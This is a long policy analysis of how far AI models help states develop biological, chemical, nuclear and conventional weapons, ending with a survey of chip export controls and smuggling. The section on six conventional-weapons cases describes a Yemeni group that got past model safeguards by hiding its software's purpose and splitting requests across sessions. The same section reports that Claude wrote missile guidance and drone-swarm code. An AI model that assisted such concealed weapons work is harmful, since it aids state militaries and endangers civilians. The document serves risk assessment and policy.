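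The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together modelled the stages of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They received training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use AI models. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

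Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group reached the step in 21 of the 22 cases. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

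That range includes both a slight handicap and a considerable advantage. Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is reasonable to conclude that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but the trial does not show that they gave no help.

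The participants' experience suggests why. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most specialised knowledge, and novices would have struggled to spot the errors. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

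Most people in the trial failed the harder tasks, so tacit knowledge seems to be a serious obstacle for novices, at least over eight weeks. A much smaller laboratory pilot, which Anthropic ran with eight people in 2024, found no advantage from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had thought, although the pilot's tasks were basic.

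### Why the trial says little about states

Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helps novices overcome a barrier that a state's own scientists have usually overcome already. Even a large effect would therefore not have shown that states gain much from AI.

The trial also left out much of what makes a weapons programme difficult. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Nobody had to produce anything in quantity, keep it stable in storage or deliver it.

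The trial may also understate what experts would gain, since they are better at spotting a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts also ask more precise questions, and warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. The models have improved a great deal since summer 2025.

A better argument from the trial is that AI gave novices a large advantage in writing plans but a small or uncertain one in carrying them out in the laboratory. States face some version of this gap too. A model may help a team choose its next experiment in an afternoon, but the experiment still takes as long as the cells or animals need.

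### What the companies' thresholds cover

AI companies test their models against thresholds of dangerous ability and tighten safeguards when a model might cross one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) divides chemical and biological weapons into known and novel, and links each type to a different kind of user.

For known weapons, Anthropic worries about individuals or small groups with limited resources. Since it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it has applied stronger safeguards to its leading models because it could no longer rule out that they would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. In February, it rated the risk that remains with those safeguards as very low but not negligible.

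For novel weapons, Anthropic worries that AI could help teams with moderate resources, which may include experts, make a weapon capable of a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help even well-resourced groups do this. It rated the risk as low, but "with substantial uncertainty".

A government that wants a weapon of a known type fits neither description. It has far more resources than a small group, and it is not trying to invent anything. Presumably Anthropic left this case out because such a government could succeed without AI. But AI might still help it finish sooner, or with fewer people who could reveal the program, and a model could do that without crossing either threshold.

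In June 2026 Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that accompanies a model's release, that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". "Well-resourced" could describe a state or a rich private group. The company still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Both judgements can be correct if the model speeds up experts' work without enabling them to make something radically new and catastrophic.

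By September, Anthropic had written that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer give this assurance about its current models. Its stricter safeguards are therefore partly a response to this uncertainty, and they do not prove that anyone has measured a large effect on experts.

### Tests that compare AI with experts

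One reason for the uncertainty is that AI models now do well on tests that used to separate experts from everyone else. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had gone in a year from scoring below world-class specialists to comfortably beating them on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, even though the specialists answered questions within their own fields.

Examination scores can mislead, however. The research institute Epoch AI criticises several of the tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* One test requires a model to find errors that the examiners have inserted into published laboratory instructions, but a real weapons scientist could look up the correct version. Another resembles a science quiz. Epoch considers the virology examination more realistic and more challenging, but it consists of questions about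 laboratory work, which a state would still have to carry out.

Research on new medicines offers better evidence about specialists. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. This early stage of drug development used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude succeeded for 14 of the targets, and between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical.

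If these figures are right, a laboratory would need to test three to five designs on average to find one that works, instead of seven to ten. That would usefully reduce the work for a competent team, though it would still have to make and test each design. However, the figures are the company's own and come from ordinary medical research.

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a researcher in AI and bioengineering, takes a middle position on such tools. It argues that they already let moderately skilled people change some properties of existing viruses, but cannot invent a wholly new virus or replace the supplies needed to make one. Its example is a biotechnology company that used AI to adapt a harmless virus for medical treatment. The project took months, and its most expensive parts were probably manufacturing and animal testing. The article adds that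 work on this scale is well within the means of a state and even of some universities.

### Whether experts gain less or more than novices

A team benefits from an AI model only if it lacks something the model can supply and is able to use what it gets. Some people emphasize the first condition and think a state gains least because it already has experts, while others emphasize the second and think it gains most because it can act on good advice.

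A simple formula shows how these conditions interact. Let *c* be a team's competence, from 0 for a novice to 1 for the best specialists in the world, and let *m* be the model's competence on the same scale. The model can add *m* − *c* to the team's competence. If the team can use a fraction *c* of this, it gains *c*(*m* − *c*), which is highest when the team is half as competent as the model (*c* = *m*/2).

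If the model is exactly as good as the best specialists (*m* = 1), they gain nothing from it, novices gain almost nothing, and a team halfway between gains the most. If the model is 50% better than the best specialists (*m* = 1.5), teams at *c* = 0.75 gain the most (0.56), but the best specialists gain nearly as much (0.50). The scale is invented and the real relationship is surely messier, but the example suggests that the argument that experts gain least holds only until models overtake them.

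Models seem to have reached that point for some kinds of reading, planning and design, but not for manual work. So the states with the most to gain now are probably those with trained biologists and decent laboratories but limited expertise in some fields. North Korea may be one, given its reportedly limited skill in genetic engineering. A large, experienced programme would gain less in those fields, although it might save time and staff.

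Better advice could also help a state avoid dead ends. Russia or China could afford to pursue several lines of research at once and drop the ones that failed, while a poorer country might have the money for only one. A model that reliably predicted which lines would fail would help the poorer country more. But if the model was often confidently wrong, the poorer country would have less money left to recover from following bad advice.

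### Chemical weapons

Most of the evidence concerns biology. Chemical weapons are not among the seven kinds of misuse that Anthropic's September report covers, and the toxin cases come closest to them. Anthropic's thresholds, however, treat chemical and biological weapons together.

AI probably adds little to a state's work on known chemical weapons. The science is old, and the harder problems are getting the materials, producing the weapons safely in quantity and delivering them. A model might help engineers run a plant or find a fault, but they could get much of the same help from the civilian chemical industry.

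Researchers already use AI to look for new medicines, and a state could use similar tools to look for new harmful compounds, as Anthropic fears in the toxin cases. Its chemists would still have to make and test each candidate, so the number of failed candidates matters, as it does in protein design. Nobody has published a controlled trial showing whether AI helps a state's chemists with this work, or how much it speeds them up.

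### The measurement that would settle it

The most useful experiment would be a randomised trial with trained scientists. Researchers would recruit teams of varying experience, give them a well-equipped laboratory and ask them to complete a harmless project with the same difficult stages as a weapons programme. Half the teams would have the latest AI models without safeguards, and half would have only the tools scientists used before AI models existed.

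The trial should measure how long the teams take, how many attempts fail and how many people they need, as well as whether they finish. Experienced teams might all finish eventually, so a pass rate would miss any gain in speed. Hong and colleagues also learned more from the intermediate steps than from the final result. The project should include producing something harmless in quantity and keeping it stable in storage, because biological programmes have had the most trouble with those stages.

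If AI halved the time to a laboratory result but hardly changed the time to a stable product, a state's research would improve but it would not have an arsenal much sooner. If AI also sped up production, the case for withholding the best models from states would be much stronger. Testing another group of teams with only open-weight models would show how much a state loses when it cannot use closed ones. If that group did nearly as well as the teams with closed models, restricting those models would achieve little.

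Such a trial would be expensive. Hong and colleagues enrolled 153 novices, which was still too few, and qualified teams cost far more than undergraduates. Each team could do two comparable projects, one with AI and one without, which would reduce the number of teams required. The trial might still last a year or more, and better models would be available by then.

Governments are the obvious organisations to test how much AI adds to a state's weapons work, because they know which stages have delayed real programmes and could keep sensitive results secret. Companies currently decide for themselves what to measure. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in remarks quoted by Gounder that no US policy requires anyone to evaluate frontier models for biological risks to national security.

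## How much AI adds to nuclear, conventional and new strategic weapons

There is more direct evidence about missiles and drones than about biological weapons. Much of the performance of missiles and drones comes from software, which AI models write well. The report that contained Anthropic's five biological cases also describes six people or groups who used Claude for conventional weapons work. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

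### Six cases of conventional weapons work

The project that got furthest was in northern Yemen, much of which the Houthi movement controls, though Anthropic does not link the group behind it to any government. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres and a third family of missiles. It used Claude in place of software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid the purpose of the software and split the work over many sessions. It then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours why the test had failed.

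A team in Russia, probably a small group of freelancers, wrote software for a swarm of attack drones meant to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards but tested the swarm only in simulation. It claimed to have money from the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this. In the other Russian case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find foreign goods, probably for government and defence customers.

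Two of the Chinese users were developing military systems. One, whom Anthropic associates with a defence manufacturer, wrote a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had Claude critique each draft as a hostile reviewer. The other, a defence researcher with links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, built about 16 software modules for jamming radars and deciding which air defences to attack first. Partway through, this researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The third Chinese user led a three-person team that prepared briefings for senior officials on foreign microwave weapons.

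Claude wrote parts of the weapons' software in these cases, whereas in most of the biological cases it helped with planning and paperwork. That makes real uplift more plausible, although Anthropic again had nothing to compare the work with. The users already had the hardware and the expertise to work on it, so Claude mainly saved them labour. This probably helps a group like the Yemeni one most, because it has fewer engineers than a Chinese defence institute.

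Losing their accounts may not have delayed these projects much. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work offline without Claude, and the Chinese radar researcher was also running another model on an internal network.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Chinese military tenders provide evidence that does not depend on an AI company. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to recognise targets in satellite and drone images, to detect submarines, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months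 away, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 such AI-related contract awards to 1,560 Chinese organisations over the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutes won the most.

More recent requests name particular language models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe one for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and another for a cyber training range with an "intelligent attack" capability. In late 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from the previous six months. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025)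 cites a Reuters count of a dozen tenders that year, with only one mentioning Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so nobody could cut off the PLA's access to them.

A tender shows what an army wants, but even a signed contract does not show that the product works. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records, but according to The Jerusalem Post it could not confirm that all the products existed.

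Russia has an immediate use for AI because both sides in its war with Ukraine depend on drones. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that it had examined a Russian attack drone that could search for targets by itself. Anthropic reports that a hacking group whose methods match Russian state espionage used AI to automate much of its work. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. A government may therefore gain more from using AI to steal a working design than from using it to develop its own.

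Anthropic also found an Iran-linked user compiling guides to the movements and weaknesses of US naval forces from public photographs, transponder signals and satellite images. North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI. The report shows that he wants such weapons but is poor evidence that they work.

### Tests of targeting and weapons engineering

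Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of what models can do by themselves. Some concern targeting, which means identifying a person or object and locating it. In one test, models had to work out which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read the typical sample, which Claude Mythos Preview read and assessed in 11 minutes.

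In another test, models had to work out where a photograph was taken from the image alone. Mythos Preview's median error over 6,000 photographs was 37 kilometres. The best players of GeoGuessr, an online game with a similar task, had a median error of 151 kilometres, though on different images. When models tried to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of posts, their median errors were similar, ranging from 20 to 31 kilometres. At least one model placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of their home. Anthropic did not test whether models can track a moving unit on a battlefield, which matters more in war.

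In the weapons tests, models had to write flight software for a simulated drone. Each model wrote code, flew the drone, studied the results and tried again, usually for a total of 12 flights. The results below include Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and Sonnet 5, a weaker Claude model.

| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, conspicuous vehicle | 80% | 70% | 15% | 5% |
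| Hit a conspicuous vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Drop a load within 5 m of a still, marked target | Nearly 100% | 92% | 83% | 92% |
| Drop a load within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 53% | Under 50% |

None of the models could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. Opus 5 hit its target on 20% of launches across all settings. It beat the others partly because it wrote a small simulator and tested its software there before using up a flight. In a separate navigation test, Opus 5 got within five metres of its destination about a third of the time when the satellite signal cut out near the end of a flight. Every model did badly when a false signal drifted slowly off course.

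Anthropic calls these results a floor because the models had no internet access, no library of finished solutions and no help from a human engineer. That is fair for software, but the simulated world was much simpler than the real one, and nobody had to build or fly anything. The tests also do not measure uplift, since every model worked alone.

The easier tasks were not new either. Anthropic notes that some Ukrainian drones already guide themselves over the last few hundred metres once an operator has chosen a target. For a state with a large arms industry, a model that can write guidance software mostly saves engineers' time, which is valuable when the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks. A poorer state might get a guidance system it could not otherwise have developed, but it would still need motors, explosives and a factory.

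### Why nuclear material matters more than design

Nuclear weapons depend much less on software. The United States spent more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget on the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed and built the bombs. Even if an AI model had done all of Los Alamos's work for free, the project would still have cost about 96% as much.

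Those figures slightly understate the value of knowledge. The United States pursued several ways of producing the material at once because nobody knew which would work, and better advice might have saved it from building some of the plants. Allison and Herzog think language models may guide decisions about designing and running such plants today. A model that helped engineers find faults could also reduce the years many programmes lose to faulty equipment. But nobody has published a test of this, and the plant would still need specialised parts, a lot of construction and time to run.

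AI could help a programme buy those parts. The Russian procurement manager in Anthropic's report used Claude to find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong, write emails that hid the real customer, and compare prices for about 40 items per tender. None of the goods Anthropic lists was specifically nuclear, but a nuclear programme under sanctions needs the same kind of clerical work. Each request looked innocent by itself, so model safeguards are unlikely to catch much of this work. But the supplier still has to ship the goods, so customs officers have a chance to stop them.

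Russia, China and North Korea already have nuclear weapons and fissile material, so improving their arsenals depends more on missiles, submarines and reliable warheads. Better guidance software for conventional missiles may also help nuclear ones. AI could therefore improve an existing nuclear arsenal well before it helped another country get its first bomb.

### A model of hiding and detection

Allison and Herzog also use their index of a proliferator's advantage to estimate how many secret nuclear programmes would escape detection over ten years. They start with a rate of new secret programmes, λ, of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. This comes from giving each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5% chance of starting one in any year. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of detection at time *t*, the expected number of undetected programmes over *T* years is

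R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ [1 − p(t)] dt

The chance of detection depends on the index, RAI, which is positive when the proliferator is ahead:

p = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

This curve is so steep that detectors find 98% of programmes when they are ten points ahead, but only about 12% when the proliferator is ten points ahead. Once the proliferator has a clear lead, each year therefore adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected programmes.

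The three scenarios differ in how quickly a proliferator's ability to hide improves, with early doubling times of 36, 25 and 7 months. Allison and Herzog also test a crash programme of better detection. Multiplying the years that the proliferator is ahead by 0.045 reproduces nearly all their results:

| Scenario | Proliferator overtakes | Years ahead by year 10 | Years × 0.045 | Published R(10) |
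|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI | Year 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Medium AI | Year 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Fast AI | Year 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slow AI, better detection | After year 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium AI, better detection | Year 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fast AI, better detection | Year 1.4 | 8.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The model's assumptions ensure that the proliferator eventually overtakes the detectors, and the speed of AI progress affects only when this happens. The proliferator's score rises towards a ceiling of 120, while ordinary upgrades raise the detectors' score from 50 to only 59 and the crash programme raises it to 82. In the slow scenario, the crash programme seems to remove almost all the risk only because the calculation stops after ten years. Under the same equations, the proliferator would overtake the detectors about four months later.

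The most alarming result depends on a further assumption, that rulers who notice hiding has become easy will attempt more secret programmes. Allison and Herzog let the rate of attempts rise as much as fourfold, and the fast scenario then produces an average of 1.44 undetected programmes in a decade and a 76% chance of at least one. Without that assumption, the average could not exceed about 0.45, however good AI became. They say they chose these values for plausibility, not from precedent. They check the basic rate against secret programmes discovered since 1991, but that record omits any that stayed secret.

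They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fast scenarios. Their equation gives a reduction of only about 6%, because the chance of escaping detection would fall from 90% to 85%. The difference matters because they recommend raising that minimum as one of the most effective policies.

The biggest uncertainty is whether hiding a nuclear programme gets easier as fast as AI gets better. The seven-month doubling time describes certain abilities of AI models, not the ability to conceal a uranium enrichment plant. Allison and Herzog's model accounts for the limits on material only through its ceiling of 120. They argue that AI combined with 3D printing could let a country make more parts at home, leaving fewer purchases to detect. This is the most plausible way for AI to help with the material itself, but the plant would still need space,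 power and uranium. The model is a good reason to improve detection early, but it is not independent evidence that AI will make secret bombs likely.

### Cyberattacks and drone swarms

New strategic weapons have no track record, so assessing them means asking how each might work and what would limit it. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after suffering a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study deterrence at the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways to remove that ability in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut its leaders off from them, or shoot down the missiles it fires back.

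Of the possible new strategic weapons, a cyberattack needs the least new hardware. An attack that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure would by itself give only what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. It would undermine nuclear deterrence only if it also disabled the networks that carry launch orders. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider cyber perhaps the most plausible way to do this, because a deep underground bunker can survive a missile but still needs a connection to the forces it commands.

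State hackers already use AI to work faster. The Russian group in Anthropic's report had agents that rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. But shutting down a nuclear command system is much harder than stealing email. The attacker cannot rehearse on the real network, and the victim needs only one working channel to order a strike. The victim might also notice the intrusion and assume a nuclear attack was coming, which could start a war when the attacker had hoped to win without one.

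Drone swarms mostly threaten conventional forces. AI could coordinate more drones than human operators can control, and Hendrycks and colleagues place "next-generation drones" in the subnuclear group. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons might also knock out command posts or nuclear weapons quickly enough to prevent retaliation. This is plausible for bombers parked in the open, but a small drone cannot carry enough explosive to destroy a missile in a hardened silo and is unlikely to reach a submarine on patrol. Drones with longer range and heavier loads cost more, so a country would need a very large industry to build enough of them.

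### Finding mobile launchers and submarines

Russia, China and North Korea put some of their nuclear missiles on vehicles so that an enemy cannot be sure where they are. AI is well suited to searching for these launchers. Lalwani and Winter-Levy point out that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. It could also train software on pictures of the launchers, and China shows many of its launchers in public parades. A better search could greatly reduce the area an attacker needs to hit.

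The countries hiding the launchers can respond cheaply by building decoys, covering roads with netting, or moving the launchers faster and under cloud cover. In a crisis, they could also attack the satellites. The searcher must then find every launcher, tell it from the decoys, and track it until the attacking missiles arrive.

Submarines are even harder to find. Software could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, and underwater drones could carry some of those sensors. But the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and radar barely penetrates seawater. Sound travels further, but the ocean distorts it and is full of other noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. A country can also protect its submarines by playing recordings of submarine noise elsewhere to mislead searchers.

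To prevent retaliation from a country's nuclear-armed submarines, an attacker would have to find and destroy all of them. Suppose the country has ten at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require about a 99.5% chance against each submarine. The attacker also could not confirm its chances beforehand, because a full test would mean starting a nuclear war.

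The PLA made many requests for technology to find submarines. Probasco and colleagues connect these requests to American submarines, which would matter in a war over Taiwan and are usually quieter than Chinese ones. Attack submarines threaten the ships of an invasion fleet, so China could gain a great deal from finding some of them, even if it never found every American missile submarine. If both countries improved detection equally, China's nuclear submarines would probably become vulnerable first.

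An AI system that searches for missiles or the submarines that carry them can also be dangerous before it works. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence that it can retaliate. Similarly, RAND researchers in a study described in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) thought that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might make a government feel insecure enough to build more weapons or consider striking first. That fear would be reasonable for China and North Korea, which have far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States.

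### Missile defence

A defence that could stop nearly all incoming missiles would give its owner something close to a strategic monopoly. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research might make such a defence affordable. The satellites, interceptors and guidance systems would use known technology but are currently too expensive or slow to deploy in large enough numbers. AI would help mainly by reducing the cost of putting them into space.

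A defence that stopped 95% of 300 incoming warheads would still let 15 through. But it would be much more effective combined with a first strike. If the strike destroyed 95% of the 300 before launch and the defence stopped 95% of the rest, the expected number to arrive would be 300 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.75. This is pimpale's best point, because neither system has to be perfect. But the attacker would have to trust two systems it had never tested together in war, and the surviving weapons could still include a whole submarine's missiles.

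A large defence in space would also be hard to hide. Rivals would see hundreds or thousands of launches and have time to build more missiles, add decoys or prepare to attack the satellites. They might also try to sabotage the AI project behind the defence.

### Whether faster research means faster weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up "all future military innovation". Winter-Levy, like Ding, expects armed forces to adopt new technology slowly, even if the technical problems disappeared overnight. The disagreement is largely about how much of the time needed to acquire a weapon is spent on research.

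Suppose a weapons programme needs four years of research and design, then six years of testing, construction and training. If AI made the research and design ten times faster, the programme would take 6.4 years instead of ten. It could never take less than six unless AI sped up the other stages too. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would vastly increase industrial productivity. That could happen if AI ran factories as well as laboratories, but the first such factories would take time to build. Simulation may not shorten testing much, because it is least reliable for weapons unlike anything engineers have measured before.

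The slow stages can hurt the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If a rival found a new way to track submarines every year or two, the submarine would be out of date before it went to sea. Updating warheads is also slow, since even modest changes usually take a decade.

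A country can deploy decoys and change its submarines' routes much faster than it can build a new submarine. The attacker may also need years to build sensors. The most dangerous case is therefore one in which the attacker needs only software, such as a model that suddenly extracts much more information from satellite data the attacker already has. Winter-Levy points out that other countries might not know this had happened, so they would not start to protect themselves. A network of sensors across the ocean floor would give them far more warning.

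The country with this advantage would still have to be willing to act on it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate such an attack. An authoritarian ruler has less to fear from public opinion, but he would be risking his country on a system he could not test, and officials who fear him might not tell him about its faults.

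## Whether chips and computing power can be withheld

Anyone who has an AI model can copy it, but only a few companies can make the chips it runs on. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Three companies make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to these chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. All of these companies are based in the United States or countries friendly to it. Chips are also physical goods, so customs officers can inspect them and sellers can count them.

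McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that computing hardware is the only part of AI in which the United States has a significant advantage, because China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He adds that the computing power used to train a frontier model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country that cannot get new chips falls behind quickly.

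### How the American controls work

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. The rule depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced this test with one based on performance density, meaning processing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through them.

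A company must apply for a licence to sell a chip above the thresholds to a restricted country. The rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, and they still apply when such a chip is inside a foreign server.

The United States also restricts chipmaking tools, so that China cannot easily make its own replacements for the chips it cannot buy. In December 2024 it added controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to RCR Wireless' *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a list of organisations that American firms need a licence to supply.

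End-use rules, the part of the system that deals directly with weapons, require a licence for a sale if the exporter knows the buyer will use the goods for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies is a "red flag" for such uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But an exporter usually has to rely on what the buyer tells it, and a weapons laboratory can buy through a civilian company.

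### Smuggling and shell companies

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 for 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Epoch AI estimated a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.

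C4ADS, an American non-profit that gets most of its money from the US government, has traced some of the routes through which export-restricted AI chips are sold. The Tom's Hardware article *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes three. Chinese universities and research institutes hide chip purchases in large equipment contracts. Traders send other chips through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The largest category uses layers of shell companies to conceal the real owner.

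C4ADS could document only very small amounts. It found $13.4 million worth of chips passing through third countries between 2022 and 2025, and 56 chips worth $1.7 million that research institutions bought over about six months. At roughly $30,000 each, the average price of those 56 chips, $13.4 million would buy only about 450. But C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chip, and criminal cases suggest a much larger trade. US prosecutors have accused one Californian man of smuggling more than $300 million worth.

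Some of the research institutions in the C4ADS investigation have ties to China's defence and intelligence sectors. Fifty-six chips would be enough to run a capable open-weight model for a team of weapons scientists, and customs officers are unlikely to stop every shipment of that size.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how hard it can be to tell a legal customer from a smuggler. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips, according to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Alibaba is its largest customer. American rules at the time allowed Megaspeed to keep the chips in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba, but not to send them to China.

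The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was sending chips to China despite US export restrictions. dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* gives the chronology from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued in November 2026. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

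The listing may not have stopped the supply. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department permitted the shipments.

Megaspeed denies breaking any law. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, although Nvidia had an obvious interest in that result. The joint statement announced no charges against the company, but it mentioned 17 defendants in six other smuggling investigations. The case became famous mostly because Alice Huang is the businesswoman in the reports that preceded Jensen Huang's resignation. The two Huangs are not related, and Beijing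 calls the allegations about her groundless.

### Renting chips abroad

Even if Megaspeed never moved a chip to China, it let Chinese companies use chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the customer. It changed its position in November 2026 with a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote.

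The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

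National Law Review reports that, to enforce this, the Bureau requires exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also require a licence, unless the buyer's parent company is American and the seller files monthly reports.

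The restricted countries are those under an American arms embargo, plus Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran and North Korea among them, but also Haiti and Lebanon. Saudi Arabia is not under such an embargo, so the list is a poor match for the world's authoritarian states.

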